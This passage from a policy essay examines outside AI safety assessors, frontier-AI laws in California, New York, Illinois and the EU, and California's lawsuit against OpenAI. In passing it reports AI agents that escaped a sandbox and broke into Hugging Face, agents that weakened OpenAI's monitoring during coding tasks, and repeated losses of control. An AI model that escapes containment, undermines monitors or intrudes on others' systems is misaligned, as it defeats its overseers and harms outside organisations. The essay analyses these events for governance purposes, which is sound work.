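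Money can also weaken an assessor's independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's terms are better in this respect than Anthropic's with Accenture.

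### What would prove the critics wrong

None of the four assessors appears to have published results under the November agreements by 4 December, and Transluce was only due to start that month. Their reports could still show that the limits matter less than critics fear. Transluce will disclose its requests for extra access, OpenAI's decisions on them, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI approved nearly every request and no redaction hid evidence for an important finding, the objection to Transluce's terms would be much weaker.

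Another test comes in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access. OpenAI says its relationships with assessors will deepen, but that claim will be less convincing if the second agreement still excludes internal-only models from publication.

### Four terms for the next agreement

Assessors should choose what to investigate. OpenAI could show them Control Room's register of research jobs and let them select jobs, models and dates. An assessor learns more from examining three training runs chosen freely from the full set than three that the company picked. OpenAI could refuse a particular request for security reasons, but it should do so in writing, and the assessor should be free to report the refusal.

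Any employee should also be able to speak to an assessor without asking or telling the company. Assessors should be able to read internal messages about the work they are examining, with private personnel matters removed. They would still have to check what they heard before publishing it.

Assessors should be able to publish by default, limited only by a dispute process with a deadline. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements about redactions can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The committee is meant to be independent, but it belongs to the organisation under review. A better process would give OpenAI a fixed period, for example 30 days, to object to specific passages. An arbiter chosen in advance by both sides would settle any remaining disagreement, and the assessor could publish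 everything else in the meantime. The same process should cover models in internal use, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was in internal use.

Finally, every redaction should have a reason on a public list, such as customer privacy, a security weakness or a trade secret. As with reviews of Anthropic, the assessor should also say whether the missing evidence was favourable or unfavourable. Apollo's agreement already forbids redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and the list would let readers check whether OpenAI complies.

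## Which demands the law can enforce

No American law yet requires OpenAI to give assessors access, so it could set narrow terms for them. Some other demands have a firmer legal basis. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

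### Who has to publish what

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). These developers must describe in their frameworks how they handle ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use.

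The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control. Many of the critics' current concerns, such as misleading research or a weakened monitor, count only if they could lead to harm on that scale.

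When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. This duty doesn't cover models that never leave the company. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public-records act.

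New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's requirements. However, the final text in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and it gives the company 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Companies will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what legislators first planned, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

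Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the whistleblower protections and a duty to register with the state start in 2027, while the framework and audit duties start in 2028.

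The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which involves writing a safety framework and a report on each model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
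|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Full duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |
| Published | Framework, and a report with each release | The same | The same, plus audit results | Summary of the framework |
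| Internal use | In the framework and in confidential summaries | The same | In the framework | Limited, since the duties depend on placing a model on the EU market |
| Who checks | Attorney general, Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, new state office | Attorney general, emergency agency, outside auditor | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

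For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California (0.002 per cent of revenue) and $1.5 billion in the EU (3 per cent). A state could fine a company for several violations at once, but the American laws probably rely more on embarrassment than on fines to make companies comply.

### How a published plan becomes enforceable

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write a framework but lets it choose the safeguards. The attorney general can sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

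This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises that monitors will cover every internal job in which a model uses tools, and another writes that it may monitor internal use where appropriate. If both leave their monitors off during the same kind of test, the first has broken its framework and could pay up to $1 million. The second has probably kept to its own, even though it was no more careful.

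OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company has designated as its framework under California's SB 53, often leaves OpenAI discretion over what it does. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable". Its risk process covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. SB 53 gives that risk as one example of the internal risks a framework must address, so OpenAI's coverage looks narrower than the law requires.

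The framework also has a tier for models that can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring. But OpenAI attaches no specific safeguard to this tier and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory." Otherwise, the tier could have supported a demand for a minimum detection rate, especially after OpenAI's results for Astra.

Other sentences are firm enough to check. OpenAI wrote that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing connections). An investigator could search the job records for any model that ran without a sandbox. The escape in July doesn't prove the statement false, because there was a sandbox and it failed.

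OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards is in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the framework SB 53 requires. If OpenAI broke the promise, the attorney general couldn't simply cite a breach of the required framework. He could still use the part of SB 53 that forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. That violation is harder to prove, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company may have meant its promise when it made it.

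Anthropic also has two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin claims that the framework is a weaker supplement to the policy and contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Zvi reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, which doesn't settle whether Calvin's reading is correct.

Calvin's claim would be false if the framework contained even one sentence committing Anthropic to a specific action before or during internal use. If the framework didn't discuss internal use at all, Anthropic would be breaking SB 53. But the law only requires a company to describe its approach, so a company could discuss internal use at length, commit to nothing, and arguably comply. So Calvin's claim could be true even if Anthropic hasn't broken the law.

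New York's requirement for detail should make vague frameworks harder to defend, and the RAISE Act gives the state authority to make rules. The new office could use that authority to explain what "in detail" means, for example by asking companies what share of internal activity their monitors cover. Otherwise, companies may learn what the phrase requires only when the attorney general sues one of them.

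### The demands compared with the laws

Few of the demands from the seven cases are already legal duties. "Arguably" in the table means that a regulator or court could read an existing duty as including the demand, but a company could reasonably disagree.

| Demand | Does a law require it? | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Results of planted-error tests, and a list of safety conclusions that rest on unchecked AI research | No | Summarise risk assessments and their results |
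| The largest gap in ability at which debate works | No | None |
| A monitorability figure and a minimum detection rate | Arguably | Describe how the company manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight |
| The results that would change a risk rating | Arguably | Describe the thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Separate results for tests that the model recognised | No | Summarise results |
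| A public reason for every redaction | Partly | Explain redactions in documents that the law requires, but not in assessors' reviews |
| A safety case before each large training run | No | Describe how the company reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| An independent investigation of every serious incident | No | Report a narrow class of incidents to the state |
| The yearly share of computing power spent on alignment | No | None |
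| Conditions for stopping | Arguably | Describe the safeguards that follow when a model reaches a threshold |
| Notice before weakening a commitment | Partly | Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Assessors who choose what to examine and can publish | Partly, in Illinois from 2028 | Undergo a yearly outside audit |
| Employees free to speak to assessors | No | Let safety staff report dangers to the authorities |

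EU rules may help with the demand about risk ratings. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For models that the Act covers, OpenAI also promises to update its report if a serious incident or anything else materially undermines the justification. Critics want Anthropic to publish similar conditions for its misalignment rating. OpenAI hasn't promised to publish its conditions, but it couldn't easily claim that they were impossible to write down.

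The duty to explain changes falls short of what critics want because a company could weaken its framework today and give its reasons four weeks later. The duty also applies only to the framework the law requires, so a company could drop a promise from a separate voluntary policy without explaining why.

The law on incidents has a larger gap. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

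- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last kind could apply. Even that would require proof of deception and a material increase in risk. The law also excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that this exclusion applies because the agents were in a cybersecurity test. The state could plausibly respond that a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily a test of whether a model will deceive its developer.

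The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary coding tasks may fit the definition better, since nobody had designed those tasks to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's duty to report the behaviour would depend on the agents' intent and how much danger they created. A company has to judge both before anyone outside knows about the incident. A definition based on what the model did, regardless of the damage, would leave less to the company's judgement.

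When a company reports an incident, the public may learn little about it. California exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised and combined information.

Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. The protection doesn't cover conversations with outside assessors such as METR or Apollo Research, and it doesn't cover every engineer who might notice a problem.

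### Auditors with and without a duty to hire them

Illinois's law comes closest of these to requiring embedded assessment. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises its rules on auditors' access and on the publication of audit results. A company that finds the questions inconvenient would have more trouble narrowing a legal right of access than a voluntary agreement. How much outsiders gain will depend on whether auditors examine what the company did or mainly review its documents. A yearly audit also can't replace someone who is present when staff are arguing about an alert.

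California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires an AI company to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. These organisations may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly allows developers to operate without one.

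SB 813 still gives companies a reason to volunteer. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit under one of the law's standards is relevant, though not conclusive. Companies could use the audit to help defend themselves, which might lead careless ones to choose the easiest approved auditor. The state's power to remove an auditor's designation for incompetence or conflicts of interest will therefore matter.

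The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't accept work from a company if they have a financial or business relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That rule could be a problem for Accenture, which is both Anthropic's embedded evaluator and its business partner, but only if the evaluation counted as a covered audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on controls needed to comply with state law. The auditor's report goes to the audited company, and the official summary of AB 1405 mentions no duty to publish it.

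### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the events that led it to rewrite its safeguards. He alleges that the company misled the public and endangered it by developing and testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice of a flawed testing environment.

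Besides the July attack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The article also explains that the figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts these losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

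Bonta makes two claims, neither of them separately under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceived people. If a court agrees, a company's public statements about alignment could be enforceable even when they aren't in its legal framework. The state would have to show that the statements were misleading, so a company that had plainly described the gaps in its monitoring would be in a stronger position than one that had promised strong safeguards.

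The second claim is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighed the social value of testing unsafely. This claim doesn't depend on what the company promised, so OpenAI couldn't defeat it by pointing to vague wording such as "in some cases".

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also cites the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. But a problem that several companies share can still be unlawful, and the later safeguards don't show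 whether the earlier ones were adequate.

The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but how the court counts violations could matter more than that amount. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe a total of $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe a total of $5 billion.

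Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order could, for example, require monitoring during every test or an outside investigation after each escape, neither of which SB 53 requires. But a judge may not be well placed to write such rules, and an order would bind only OpenAI.

The suit may lead other companies to publish less, because OpenAI itself disclosed many of the facts that the state now uses against it. Legal duties to report incidents would reduce this problem, since a company that kept quiet would then be taking a legal risk too. As of November, no court had ruled on either claim.

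### A federal law that could override the states

Congress could override much of this state law with a single national law. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that, according to IAPP, relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York, Illinois and California have all enacted AI safety laws since it was issued.

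Anthropic shared a draft of such an act with Congress, and the draft leaked. Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law, and that its wording seems intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. He thinks some of its provisions are good, but that the federal government would have to clear "an enormously high bar" to block a company's system. Zvi considers the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doesn't think it is clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

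Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He answered the charge that the company works to weaken regulation by saying that it had played a key part in passing SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than California adopted. In June he had also publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases, and he says critics attacked Anthropic intensely for this.

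Amodei's record is relevant but doesn't answer Calvin's point about the draft. A company can sincerely support a power to block releases and still propose a version that the government could hardly ever use. The draft's text would be better evidence of this than the company's history. The relevant details are how much proof the government would need before acting, how quickly it could act, and which state duties would disappear.

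The three state laws on frontier safety are very similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that together they have created a de facto national standard. This weakens the usual argument for a national law, that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. To avoid duplication, California and New York can both let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Congress could do the same for frameworks and audits by setting a national minimum and letting states require more.

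A national law could still do things that states can't easily do, such as applying in every state, drawing on federal intelligence about threats, and supporting agreements with other countries. Those are good reasons to pass one, but none requires Congress to cancel Illinois's audits before it has an equally strong replacement.

### Do large companies want rules that burden their rivals?

A common objection is that large companies support regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. Some evidence suggests that the industry shaped these laws. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators were seeking a common standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications,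 the content of audits and protection of proprietary information.

The best answer to the charge that some AI companies are using SB 53 against small rivals is that its thresholds put most of the burden on the accused companies themselves. A start-up that hasn't trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. A frontier developer below $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements. It doesn't need a framework.

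The objection has more force for a company just above the threshold. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.004 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Legislators could reduce the difference by making the simplest audits cheaper or phasing in the duties as revenue grows. New York already divides the cost of its new office proportionally among large developers.

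Large companies are more likely to favour rules they already meet. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, so the law mostly turned voluntary practices into legal duties. The law is still useful because a company can no longer drop these practices when they become inconvenient. But a company's support for such a law is weak evidence that it would accept a more burdensome one.

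Critics should therefore judge a proposal by what it would require of its sponsor. Anthropic, for example, could support a federal bill that kept yearly audits and required every large developer to publish the share of computing power it uses for alignment. Both rules would restrict Anthropic at least as much as any smaller rival.
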